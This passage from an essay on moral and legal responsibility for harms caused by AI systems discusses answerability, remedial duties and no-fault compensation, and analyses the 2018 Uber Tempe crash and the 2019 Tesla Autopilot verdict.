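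Kiener gives an example in which two careful people together cause a crash. Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Both the software and the tyres were necessary for the crash, and Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for all of it. He quotes Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility is not a pie in which more people means smaller slices. Making only a small contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, but it does not remove that duty. If Carol had instead designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she would not be answerable for the crash, because her system would not have caused it.

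Kiener thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. He admits that this creates a dilemma, because a family cannot question several hundred people, and he thinks picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The first half of the dilemma is a real difficulty, but the second is less serious for explanations than for punishment. It would be unfair to jail one engineer out of three hundred equally careful ones, but it is fair to ask the head of testing to explain the tests, because that person knows most about them and loses little more than some time and comfort. Kiener himself accepts that it may be right to approach those with the greatest responsibility first. Asking one person to explain the crash would be unfair only if people treated that person as the one to blame for it, which sometimes happens.

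### Volunteering to answer

Kiener had earlier argued that people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, much as they take on an obligation by promising. He was responding to a proposal that a military commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He objected that nobody can become blameworthy by announcing it. Blaming a commander who did nothing wrong would be unfitting despite the agreement, which would be unnecessary if the commander had done wrong. But people can voluntarily take on a duty to explain, because that duty does not presuppose fault.

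Promises are valuable partly because they give the recipient some control, since the recipient can insist on the promise or release the person who made it. Kiener thinks that victims have a similar interest in being owed an answer, because it gives them an active part in what happens after the harm. If the company owes the family an answer, and isn't just writing to them as a courtesy, then the family rather than the company decides when they have heard enough.

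Kiener recognises that the proposal has limits. Only people involved in developing or using the system can take on answerability for it, since a declaration by a stranger would be meaningless and possibly insulting. A victim also cannot count on anyone volunteering, so an employer or a regulator might make taking on answerability a condition of certain jobs. Kiener's later view that many people are already answerable makes the proposal easier to accept, because a volunteer then gives the family permission to turn to them first rather than creating a new responsibility. Kiener (2025) brings strict answerability and the power to take responsibility together in a book.

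Before the lorry's first trip, the developer could name a senior engineer to meet any bereaved family and answer their questions. This would be sensible if the engineer could see the test results and had some say over the release. Otherwise, the engineer would be apologising for other people's decisions, and the family would learn very little.

### Whether answers are worth much

An answer can require little of whoever gives it. Kiener accepts that when a driver was plainly careful, it may be enough for him to say briefly that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Those words could mean a great deal to the parents if a human driver said them in person, but a company could have its lawyers send the same paragraph after every crash. Kiener also suggests that once people have a fair system of answering to one another, they may no longer need blame, though he allows blame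 where an answer reveals fault. This is plausible in the lorry case, where care was taken, but much less so for the manager who deleted the bad test results, because a full and honest explanation from that manager would give the family more reason for anger.

The objection shows only that answers need checking. About a third of the harmed patients in the British survey wanted an explanation, far more than made a claim for money. An explanation is more useful when the person asking for it can ask further questions, check the replies against records and act if one is false.

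A company makes decisions for reasons and often writes them down, so it can be asked to defend them, though some people doubt that it can answer at all because it has no feelings and cannot regret anything. If a board postponed night testing to meet a launch date, the postponement reflects how the company ranked safety against speed, even if no director would have chosen that ranking alone. Sometimes the answer is odd. Ana, Ben and Carla each thought the software unsafe but released it by majority votes, so the true explanation is that a bad voting procedure produced the decision. A company's apology is weaker than a person's in that the people who made the decision may have left, but the company can also commit itself to changes that no single engineer could promise, which can make its apology stronger.

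### Explaining a model and justifying its use

Someone may be able to answer for an AI system even if nobody understands how it works. The family's question, "why did the lorry not stop?", can mean at least two things, and the system's opacity makes only one of them very hard to answer.

| | Explaining the output | Justifying the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What the family asks | Why did the software fail to detect her? | Why did you put this software on a public road? |
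| What would answer it | Sensor logs, reconstruction of the scene, study of the model | Test results, known weaknesses, comparison with human drivers, the reasons for going ahead |
| Who can answer | Engineers and investigators, perhaps only in part | The people who approved and ran the lorry |
| Does an opaque model prevent an answer? | Often | No |

Kiener similarly says that answerability is not the same as explainability, since even the human driver need not give a sophisticated account of the accident. The developer may be unable to say why one pattern of pixels produced the wrong result, but it can still say how often the software missed pedestrians in the dark, what it did about that and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. If the company replies only that "the model is a black box", it has not given the family the reasons they asked for, because that reply is about what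 caused the error.

Opacity does affect the justification, because the company must also defend using a system it could not fully understand. For a lorry, a long record of safe driving might be defence enough, but a good record would not be enough where each person needs to know the grounds for a decision about them, as when a lender must give reasons for refusing credit. An unexplained failure is also harder to prevent next time. If engineers do not know why the software missed the pedestrian, they can retrain and retest it, but they will be less sure they have fixed the fault. Da Silva notes, however, that better explanations of a model could improve public accountability without identifying anyone who was culpable.

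### Somewhere to put the questions

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The process has three stages, in which the actor gives information, the two sides debate it and the forum reaches a verdict.

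On Bovens's definition, a developer that publishes a long safety report has been open about its work but has not been held to account unless somebody can question the report and judge it. The letter from the company's lawyers does not meet the definition for the same reason. A haulage firm may also have to answer to several forums. A regulator might ask whether it followed its licence, while a coroner would ask how the pedestrian died. Each forum has some claim to an answer, though a firm that must satisfy many may spend more time defending itself than improving its lorries.

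Courts are the most powerful forums, but they can discourage candour, because an engineer who expects to be sued will say as little as possible. Aviation deals with this by separating the search for causes from the search for someone to blame. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries of its designer, manufacturer and operator can take part and bring advisers from those companies, who know how the aircraft works. Investigators study the wreckage and flight recorders, interview those involved, send a draft report to the participating countries for comment and then publish the final version with safety recommendations.

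Annex 13 also keeps witness statements and cockpit recordings confidential unless the competent authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the likely damage to investigations. England's High Court had to make that decision after a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed eleven people. The police wanted cockpit film and the pilot's statements to accident investigators. In 2016 the court released the film but not the statements, partly because pilots might otherwise stop talking to investigators. This compromise seems reasonable, since a camera records the same thing whether or not anyone fears prosecution.

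The published reports have less protection, and how much they have varies by country. US law keeps the safety board's official accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the factual findings of its investigators. In England, the Court of Appeal decided in 2014 that a family suing over a fatal flight could rely on the investigators' report. A report can also damage someone's reputation without using the word "blame", because readers who learn that a pilot skipped a check will blame the pilot themselves.

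Britain plans to use the aviation model for automated vehicles, and the model would suit the careful-lorry case well. Inspectors could compare the developer's tests with the haulage firm's logs and see how the parts of the lorry worked together, which no single company may be able to do. The US safety board's report on the fatal Uber crash of 2018 shows that investigators can examine a company's management as well as its vehicle. But investigators depend on good records, and an AI company may have updated its model or deleted its logs before they arrive. With a duty to report serious incidents, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, they would at least learn that something had happened.

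The method is harder to apply to harms that are small, common and private. Crashes of large aircraft are rare and impossible to miss. A chatbot might give thousands of people slightly dangerous advice without anyone noticing a pattern, and inspectors could not spend a year on each conversation. They would have to investigate a sample, or only the most serious cases.

Even an excellent investigation gives the family only part of what answerability requires. An inspector tells them what caused the death, but the people who decided to run the lorry may never have to defend that decision to them. Confidential interviews make this more likely, because the family may be unable to read an engineer's most candid explanation. A separate hearing or a meeting with the company could provide some of what is missing. Investigators also cannot enforce their recommendations. If they advise the developer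 to change the lorry's night cameras, the developer or a regulator still has to act on that advice.

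## Remedial responsibility and who must put things right

After an accident, investigators may recommend better night cameras, but somebody still has to fit them. Somebody should also warn the other firms that run the same lorry, and help the pedestrian's family if they can no longer pay the rent. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), the political philosopher David Miller called a duty of this kind a remedial responsibility, meaning a special obligation that other people do not share equally.

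Miller developed the idea in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), a book about which nations should relieve poverty abroad. He starts from the bad situation and looks for someone to fix it, without assuming that anybody did wrong. Brooks's *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* quotes his remark that what matters is whether we find it unacceptable if the victim "is simply left to suffer". Iwaki's *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* contrasts this with "reparatory" reasoning, which first identifies who caused or gained from a harm and then makes them repay it in proportion. A negligence claim is reparatory and gives the family nothing in the careful-lorry case, whereas remedial reasoning can begin as soon as someone notices that the family is in trouble.

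People may agree that somebody should help and still do nothing. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, mentions studies of people who collapse in the street. The victim is more likely to get help when one passer-by is present than when six are, partly because no particular member of the group would be responsible if the victim died. A police officer could solve the problem by giving each bystander a task, or a shared norm could single one of them out. Companies can behave like the bystanders. If five firms hear that the lorry's software misses pedestrians in the dark, each may assume that another has told the regulator.

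### Six links to a bad situation

Under Miller's "connection theory", who must put things right depends on how people are linked to the victim's situation. His book describes six links, and Collins (2016) defines each in one line. The table applies them to the careful-lorry case.

| Link | Who has it | In the careful-lorry case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Someone who is to blame for the situation | Nobody |
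| Outcome responsibility | Someone whose own choices produced it, with or without blame | The developer and the haulage firm, which chose to put a driverless lorry on the road |
| Causal responsibility | Someone who contributed in a purely causal way | A depot worker whose gate jammed, so that the lorry left two minutes late |
| Benefit | Someone who gains from it | Perhaps the customers, who pay less for night deliveries |
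| Capacity | Someone especially able to remedy it | The developer for the software, and insurers or the state for money |
| Community | Someone who has a relationship with the victim | Her relatives, neighbours, employer and fellow citizens |

Outcome responsibility is the strongest link to the companies here. *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah, 2017) explains that for Miller it covers consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen, even if nobody intended them. It doesn't always create a duty to repair. A shop that sells better goods than its neighbour is outcome responsible for the neighbour's lost sales but owes it nothing, because losing customers in fair competition, unlike a death on the road, is not something that others must put right. Adams (2014) points out that it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. The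 haulage firm was right to take such a risk. Adams adds that many people can share ownership of a risk, and here they might include the officials who authorised the lorry.

The benefit link is weaker than it looks, because Collins's definition requires the party to benefit from the victim being in the bad situation, and no customer gains from the pedestrian's death. Customers do gain from the cheap night freight that led to it, which seems a good reason to charge them slightly more for deliveries, but not to make them pay the family's bills.

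Miller illustrates why community matters by comparing a stranger's missing child with one's own. Anyone has a reason to help find a missing child, but the child's parents have a further reason. Brooks argues that other relationships can matter too, including membership of a profession, though he concedes that professional ties matter less than national ones. If he is right, engineers at rival companies may have some duty to share what they know about a dangerous fault.

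### When the links point to different parties

In the careful-lorry case, the developer is outcome responsible for the death and is also best able to correct the software, so it should clearly do so. The answer is less obvious if the developer has gone bankrupt and has no staff left, but 400 lorries still run its software. A rival developer had nothing to do with the crash, but its engineers could probably find the fault in a month. The haulage firms chose to use the lorries and can park them, but they cannot retrain the software.

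Miller admits that "there is no algorithm" for weighing the links, and says that people must rely on their intuitions about which matter more. Dzah suggests a partial procedure, which is to first exclude everyone who lacks the capacity to help and then weigh the other links among those who remain. In his example, a six-year-old scatters his toys across the living room. If the boy can't clear them up, parents who want a tidy room will have to ask one of his older sisters, even though he made the mess.

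Under this procedure the bankrupt developer drops out. The haulage firms should park the lorries at once, because they are outcome responsible and can do it today. The rival's only link is its capacity, which Dzah says can mean either how effectively a party can help or how easily it can bear the cost. The rival would be the most effective at repairing the software, but that is no reason for it to work for free. It would be fairer for the haulage firms and their insurers to hire it. Dividing the repair into tasks like this settles much of the conflict between the links. A rival can take over a bankrupt company's work but not its guilt, which fits Collins's view, as reported by Da Silva, that gaps in duty are easier to fill than gaps in blame.

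A procedure that starts with capacity could tempt companies to make themselves incapable of putting things right. Miller notes that a country's ability to help abroad depends on its own past policies, such as Switzerland's choice to build an army purely for national defence. Similarly, a developer that deletes the previous version of its software after every update will have nothing to go back to when an update proves dangerous. Regulators could therefore require developers to keep old versions, just as the law requires drivers to carry insurance.

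Iwaki also points out that nobody can measure exactly how much each party contributed to a harm with many causes. He replies that the parties can meet and agree on who is able to do what, which matters more than exact shares. The firms behind a lorry could do this before its first trip. Their contract might require the haulage firm to park its lorries within an hour of a death, the developer to warn its other customers within a day, and an insurer to pay the family first and argue about shares later. Miller's links are too vague to guide anyone in the hour after a crash, but they would still be useful for judging whether the contract was fair.

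### Harms that no single decision produced

Sometimes the bad situation is a pattern of harm. For example, driverless lorries from several companies might hit more pedestrians in poor districts, where the roads have few lights and no pavements, because every company trained its software mainly on better roads. Each company may still have met the official safety standard. The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her "social connection model" for problems like this. Her main example was clothing factories with low pay and dangerous conditions, which survive partly because of the ordinary choices of retailers and shoppers.

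As Buddeberg explains, Young worried that when people think only of individual liability, they can excuse themselves by pointing to their ignorance, their employer or the pressure of competition. On Young's model, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. Erck's *Taking responsibility responsibly* quotes her remark that this responsibility "seeks less to reckon debts than to bring about results". Young meant her model to supplement liability, so a factory owner who locks the fire exits is still to blame for the deaths in a fire.

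A responsibility that everyone shares may leave each person unsure what to do. Young offered four grounds for dividing the work, which would apply to the dark roads as follows:

- **Power** is the ability to influence the process. The developers and the highway authority have the most.
- **Privilege** means gaining from the process, which usually makes change easier to afford. Retailers gain from cheap deliveries.
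- **Interest** means having something at stake in the change. The residents do, and they also know which crossings are dangerous.
- **Collective ability** belongs to people who are already organised, such as a residents' association or a drivers' union.

Young's list, like Miller's, gives weight to capacity and benefit, but it also includes interest as a ground, which implies that victims share the responsibility. Buddeberg defends this because victims have knowledge and motivation that others lack, and accepts that they often need other people's support. Residents' knowledge and motivation are a good reason to give them a say in the plan, but don't justify leaving them to campaign alone for street lights.

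Buddeberg applies the model to the people who label training data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. Drawing on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, she describes very short contracts, long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Someone who uses a chatbot plays a small part in this process and has almost no power over it, so Buddeberg expects change to come mainly from organised workers, public pressure and law.

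Young thought blame was usually the wrong response to people who merely take part in such processes. In a foreword to Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that people who look only forward never have to account for having done nothing. Her objection seems right, because if the developers learn about the dark roads this year and ignore them, they will deserve blame next year for neglecting a duty they knew about.

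### Designers and what their systems do

The philosopher Trystan Goetze puts more of the responsibility on designers. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze argues that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they are not to blame for it. The argument relies on "moral entanglement", a close tie between a person's identity or role and what someone or something else does. Honoré's example of parents who pay for a window their child broke illustrates this tie. Even if they supervised the child well, it would be strange for them to treat the broken window as none of their business. Goetze thinks that designers have a similar tie to the systems they make, and that taking responsibility can mean accepting new obligations without admitting fault.

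*Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame* (2018) supports part of this view by arguing that an action can be morally inadequate without being wrong, and that the main sign of inadequacy is a need for repair. On Kiener's account of answerability, the lorry's engineers should explain themselves to the family, and on Goetze's account they also have a reason to help make amends.

The comparison with parents has limits, because an engineer's tie to a lorry is much weaker than a parent's tie to a child. She may work on the braking software for six months and then move to another company, and she has no power to take any lorry off the road. It seems reasonable to expect less of her, though she could still tell investigators what she remembers. The company has to do most of the work of putting things right, because it has the money and the authority.

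### What repair can involve

Care for the people affected comes first. If the pedestrian had survived, she might have needed surgery, months of rehabilitation and a home without stairs. Her family needs income and perhaps counselling. People can provide this help without understanding the software, so it need not wait for the investigation.

The companies can also withdraw the system. The haulage firm can park its lorries that night, and the developer may be able to switch off night driving remotely or restore an earlier version of the software. Some AI systems are much harder to withdraw. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical settings of the trained model, it cannot take back the copies on other people's computers. Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to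 delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' photos. Withdrawal can also be dangerous, because more people might die if tired human drivers take over the driving.

Retraining is slower: engineers can collect or simulate scenes like the fatal one, add them to the training data and train the software again. But a model that improves on the new examples may get worse at something else. The lorry might start braking for shadows and cause crashes behind it, so the engineers have to repeat their old tests as well as run new ones. For a lender, the equivalent repair might be to search for a model that predicts repayment equally well and treats applicants more fairly.

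The developer should warn other people at risk, because it has a list of its customers and the haulage firm may not know who else runs the same software. The warning should describe the conditions in which the software failed, because a firm that hears only of "an incident" cannot tell whether its own routes are dangerous.

The companies can also change how they work, for example by lowering the lorry's speed on unlit roads or having each overseer watch fewer vehicles. Such changes are often the quickest way to reduce the danger, because they can work even if nobody knows why the software failed. They may also matter a great deal to the family. Harmed patients and their relatives wanted to hear that the institution had learnt from its error, and bereaved people may want the same.

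### Compensation without fault

New Zealand's public insurance scheme, which replaced most personal injury lawsuits in 1974, covers everyone in the country, including visitors, whether or not anybody was at fault. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies to fund it, and general taxation funds cover for people who are not earning. Under the Accident Compensation Act 2001, a person normally receives 80% of their earnings if an injury stops them from working. If the injury kills them, their partner receives 60% of that amount and each child receives 20%, up to a combined limit of 100%.

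If the careful-lorry case happened in New Zealand and the pedestrian had earned NZ$1,500 a week, her family would receive 80% of that, or NZ$1,200 a week, with NZ$720 going to her husband and NZ$240 to each of her two children. They would also get a grant towards the funeral. They would receive the same amount if the driver had been human. In Miller's terms, the scheme relies mostly on capacity and community.

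The scheme covers only personal injury, so it would pay nothing to an applicant wrongly refused a loan by a lender's software. Paying the family also does not make the lorry any safer.

The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in 1986. The government taxes each dose 75 cents for every disease it protects against and uses the money to fund the payments. The standard payment for a death is US$250,000. People must generally apply to the scheme before they can sue a manufacturer. This scheme is a closer model for AI products because the money comes from the product that sometimes does harm. A government could similarly charge driverless lorries by the mile.

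### Fairness to the innocent, blame and deterrence

Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view that whether it is fair to burden someone depends on how responsible they are. On this view, it is unfair to make people help merely because they can. But if nobody else pays for the death in the careful-lorry case, the family, who are as innocent as anyone, bear the whole loss. A small levy on many people seems fairer.

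The duty to help also has limits. Miller discusses the suggestion that a rescuer should accept about as much risk as people run in daily life, such as when driving or crossing a road. A rival developer might owe a few days of its engineers' time, but it need not ruin itself. Miller accepts that this can leave a "protection gap", in which victims may rightly demand help and every possible helper may rightly refuse. Public schemes make such gaps less common because they divide a large cost into very small shares. Athol Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, also thinks capacity alone is too simple a test of who should act, and proposes a way to decide when companies should step in. For the lorry, a sensible order would start with the firms that chose to run it and turn to outsiders only if those firms failed.

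Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory may leave people who caused a harm, and are to blame for it, with no duty to remedy it. The manager who deleted the lorry's bad test results could be an example. Once dismissed, the manager has no engineers to direct, so others have to repair the software. But the manager still deserves blame, and whoever pays for the repair can try to recover the cost. Environmental law often works this way. Voices for Sustainability, a University of Helsinki blog, describes a "secondary" responsibility that requires someone else to restore polluted land if, for instance, nobody knows who polluted it. The US Superfund law of 1980 lets the government clean up a dangerous site quickly and then seek the money from the companies responsible. Some insurers similarly pay crash victims first and try to recover the money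 later. Recovery fails if the wrongdoer has no money, but making the victim wait would not change that.

A more serious worry is that spreading the cost evenly weakens deterrence. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, accepts that making polluters pay discourages pollution. A levy can restore much of the lost deterrence by varying with each company's record. Suppose that a scheme pays £2 million for each death and that one developer's lorries kill someone once in every 100 million miles. The scheme must charge that developer 2p a mile to cover its payments. A safer developer, whose lorries kill someone once in every 200 million miles, would pay 1p. Over 50 million miles a year, the lower rate would save it £500,000, which might pay for many night cameras.

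Such a levy has the same weakness as compulsory insurance. A new driving system has too short a record to show how dangerous it is, so the regulator would still need the power to take the lorries off the road.

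## Crashes of automated vehicles

Unlike in the careful-lorry case, somebody did something wrong in most real crashes. Often several people and companies did, so courts and regulators have to decide what to ask of each of them. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the person in the driver's seat was convicted of a crime, but the company was not. A jury put most of the blame for a 2019 crash on the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, lost its permit in 2023 partly because of what it failed to tell regulators.

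### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose investigations do not assign blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

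| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Made the same two predictions again |
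| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency, then held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The design decisions behind the crash were ordinary ones made by people at Uber, although nobody could have predicted that exact sequence of labels. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it never detected that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently, and they relied on the human to act in the meantime, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's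 own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

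Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and recommended further work on what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. If she completes it, a court can reduce her felony to a misdemeanour.

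### Whether the driver deserved the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect a machine in a similar way. When a complex system fails, the nearest person bears the moral and legal responsibility despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation. Companies may arrange this on purpose, but it can also happen by accident, through the system's design and the way journalists cover the failure.

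One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators made this mistake largely because the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water there was, and the readings they relied on were misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about a recurring clog that helped to start the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

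Vasquez is a less clear example because she met the ordinary conditions for blame. She had an unobstructed view of Herzberg and needed no instruments to see her. Uber had trained her to watch for people crossing the road and had told its operators not to use their phones. She could have left her phone in her bag, but she put a television show ahead of other people's safety, much as the texting driver put a message first.

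Vasquez's best defence is that Uber gave her a job that people do badly. The NTSB found that research consistently shows humans are very poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. She had completed the same route more than 70 times. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, regards her loss of vigilance as inevitable and criticises the NTSB for naming her as the probable cause while treating Uber as only a contributor. This would be a good defence for an operator whose mind wandered while she was looking at the road, but it does not excuse starting a television show before the car had left the garage. It still reduces her blame, because a more conscientious operator might also have reacted too late after half an hour with nothing to do.

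The stronger complaint is that criminal blame stopped with her. Uber originally put two people in each test car but had cut this to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, of whom Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The company therefore knew that operators used their phones, yet it continued to rely on a single operator as its main protection against fatal software errors. That looks like negligence at least, but prosecutors may not have been able to prove a crime. Polk's letter doesn't help settle this, because Polk gave no reasons in it. Prosecutors owe the public an explanation when they decide not to charge a company over a death.

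Someone who really was at fault can still be a moral crumple zone, if her fault makes it easier to overlook everyone else's. Probation seems a roughly proportionate sentence for what Vasquez did, but it is unfair that nobody who designed her job faced any comparable judgement.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), so they did not have to wait for the criminal case to get money. The settlement also meant that no court examined the company's conduct in a trial. Most of the public explanation came from the NTSB, whose investigators could check what people told them. For example, Vasquez said she had been looking at the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not been using it.

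Uber made repairs to the car before anyone had decided who was to blame. By December 2018 it had stopped the software from discarding an object's history, removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before impact. The city of Tempe put rocks in place of a decorative brick path on the central reservation that had looked like a route across the road. But more than a year and a half after the death, the NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no proper safety review of companies that wanted to test automated cars.

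### Tesla in Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

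McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's estate, who then took Tesla to trial. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features: a system to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on that stretch of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla liable. It was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal.

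The jurors put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee. They valued the two victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla had to pay 33% of that. They also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $59.0m | $70.0m | $129.0m |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.5m | $46.9m | $86.4m |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5m | $23.1m | $42.6m |
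| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0m |
| Total that Tesla owes | | | $242.6m |

Dividing the compensation this way is fair to Tesla but risky for the victims. Few drivers could pay McGee's share of $86.4 million, so Angulo and Benavides's family will lose whatever part of it his settlement did not cover. If Florida applied the rule that many courts use for the two careless hunters, the plaintiffs could collect the full $129 million from Tesla, which could then try to recover McGee's share from him.

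It is also unclear what the 33% measures. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly law group that supports Tesla's appeal, notes that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, so jurors could hold Tesla liable without finding it careless. The percentage may therefore combine how much the defect contributed to the crash with how badly the jurors thought Tesla had behaved. Jurors may also blame a machine less when a human shares control of it, as Awad and colleagues' participants did. The percentage is therefore a reasonable way to divide damages but does not reliably measure what anyone deserves.

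### Whether Tesla deserved to be punished

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the appeal was still at the written-argument stage, and business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla.

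Much of the appeal is about desert. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts have compared to the conduct required for a manslaughter conviction. Tesla (2025) had already told the trial court that its conduct was "not reprehensible". The Washington Legal Foundation agrees, arguing that Tesla followed industry standards and took steps to reduce misuse of Autopilot, and that somebody else was mainly at fault.

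McGee's greater fault is the weakest of these. When two people are both reckless, the less reckless one is still to blame. If the manager who deleted the lorry's bad test results had sold the software to a drunken haulier, the manager would deserve no less blame.

The argument from industry standards is stronger, because a company that does what its competitors do is seldom grossly negligent. The Chamber of Commerce adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the jury judged an old car with hindsight. But in 2017, before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention. It was responding to a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Tesla had therefore been specifically warned about the kind of inattention that killed Benavides, whatever other carmakers were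 doing.

Tesla's efforts to reduce misuse are the best argument against punishment. According to the Foundation, the company studied how attentive drivers were and kept improving its warnings. People who try to reduce a danger usually show more regard for others than people who ignore it. How much this helps Tesla depends on whether those efforts were serious and on what the company was telling customers at the same time. The plaintiffs' lawyer says Tesla put Autopilot on the road before it was safe. *Electrek*, a news site that is often critical of Tesla, says McGee trusted Autopilot to prevent such a crash because of how Tesla had promoted it. Tesla looks negligent on the public evidence, but it is much less clear that its conduct came close to manslaughter.

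The Chamber also warns that carmakers will stop adding safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. This would be a good objection if the feature were a stronger seat belt, but Autopilot gives drivers less to do, and people with less to do pay less attention. Autopilot therefore needs a reliable check on the driver's attention to be safe, and a company that sells it without one creates some of the danger. The Chamber makes a stronger point when it notes that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's functions. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the same thing in a more recent crash in Texas, where a Tesla drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

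The size of the award is a separate dispute. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If that means the full $129 million in compensation, the cap is $387 million and the award is well within it. If it means only Tesla's share, as Tesla and the three states argue, the cap is $127.8 million and Tesla's total bill would fall to $170.4 million. The Foundation thinks the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, which would reduce the total to $85.2 million.

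A cap based on Tesla's share would produce odd results. If McGee had also been drunk and the jury had therefore put 90% of the responsibility on him, Tesla's share would have been $12.9 million and the cap $38.7 million, even though Tesla had behaved in the same way. Caps make awards more predictable, which is useful to companies and insurers, but they don't match awards to what defendants deserve.

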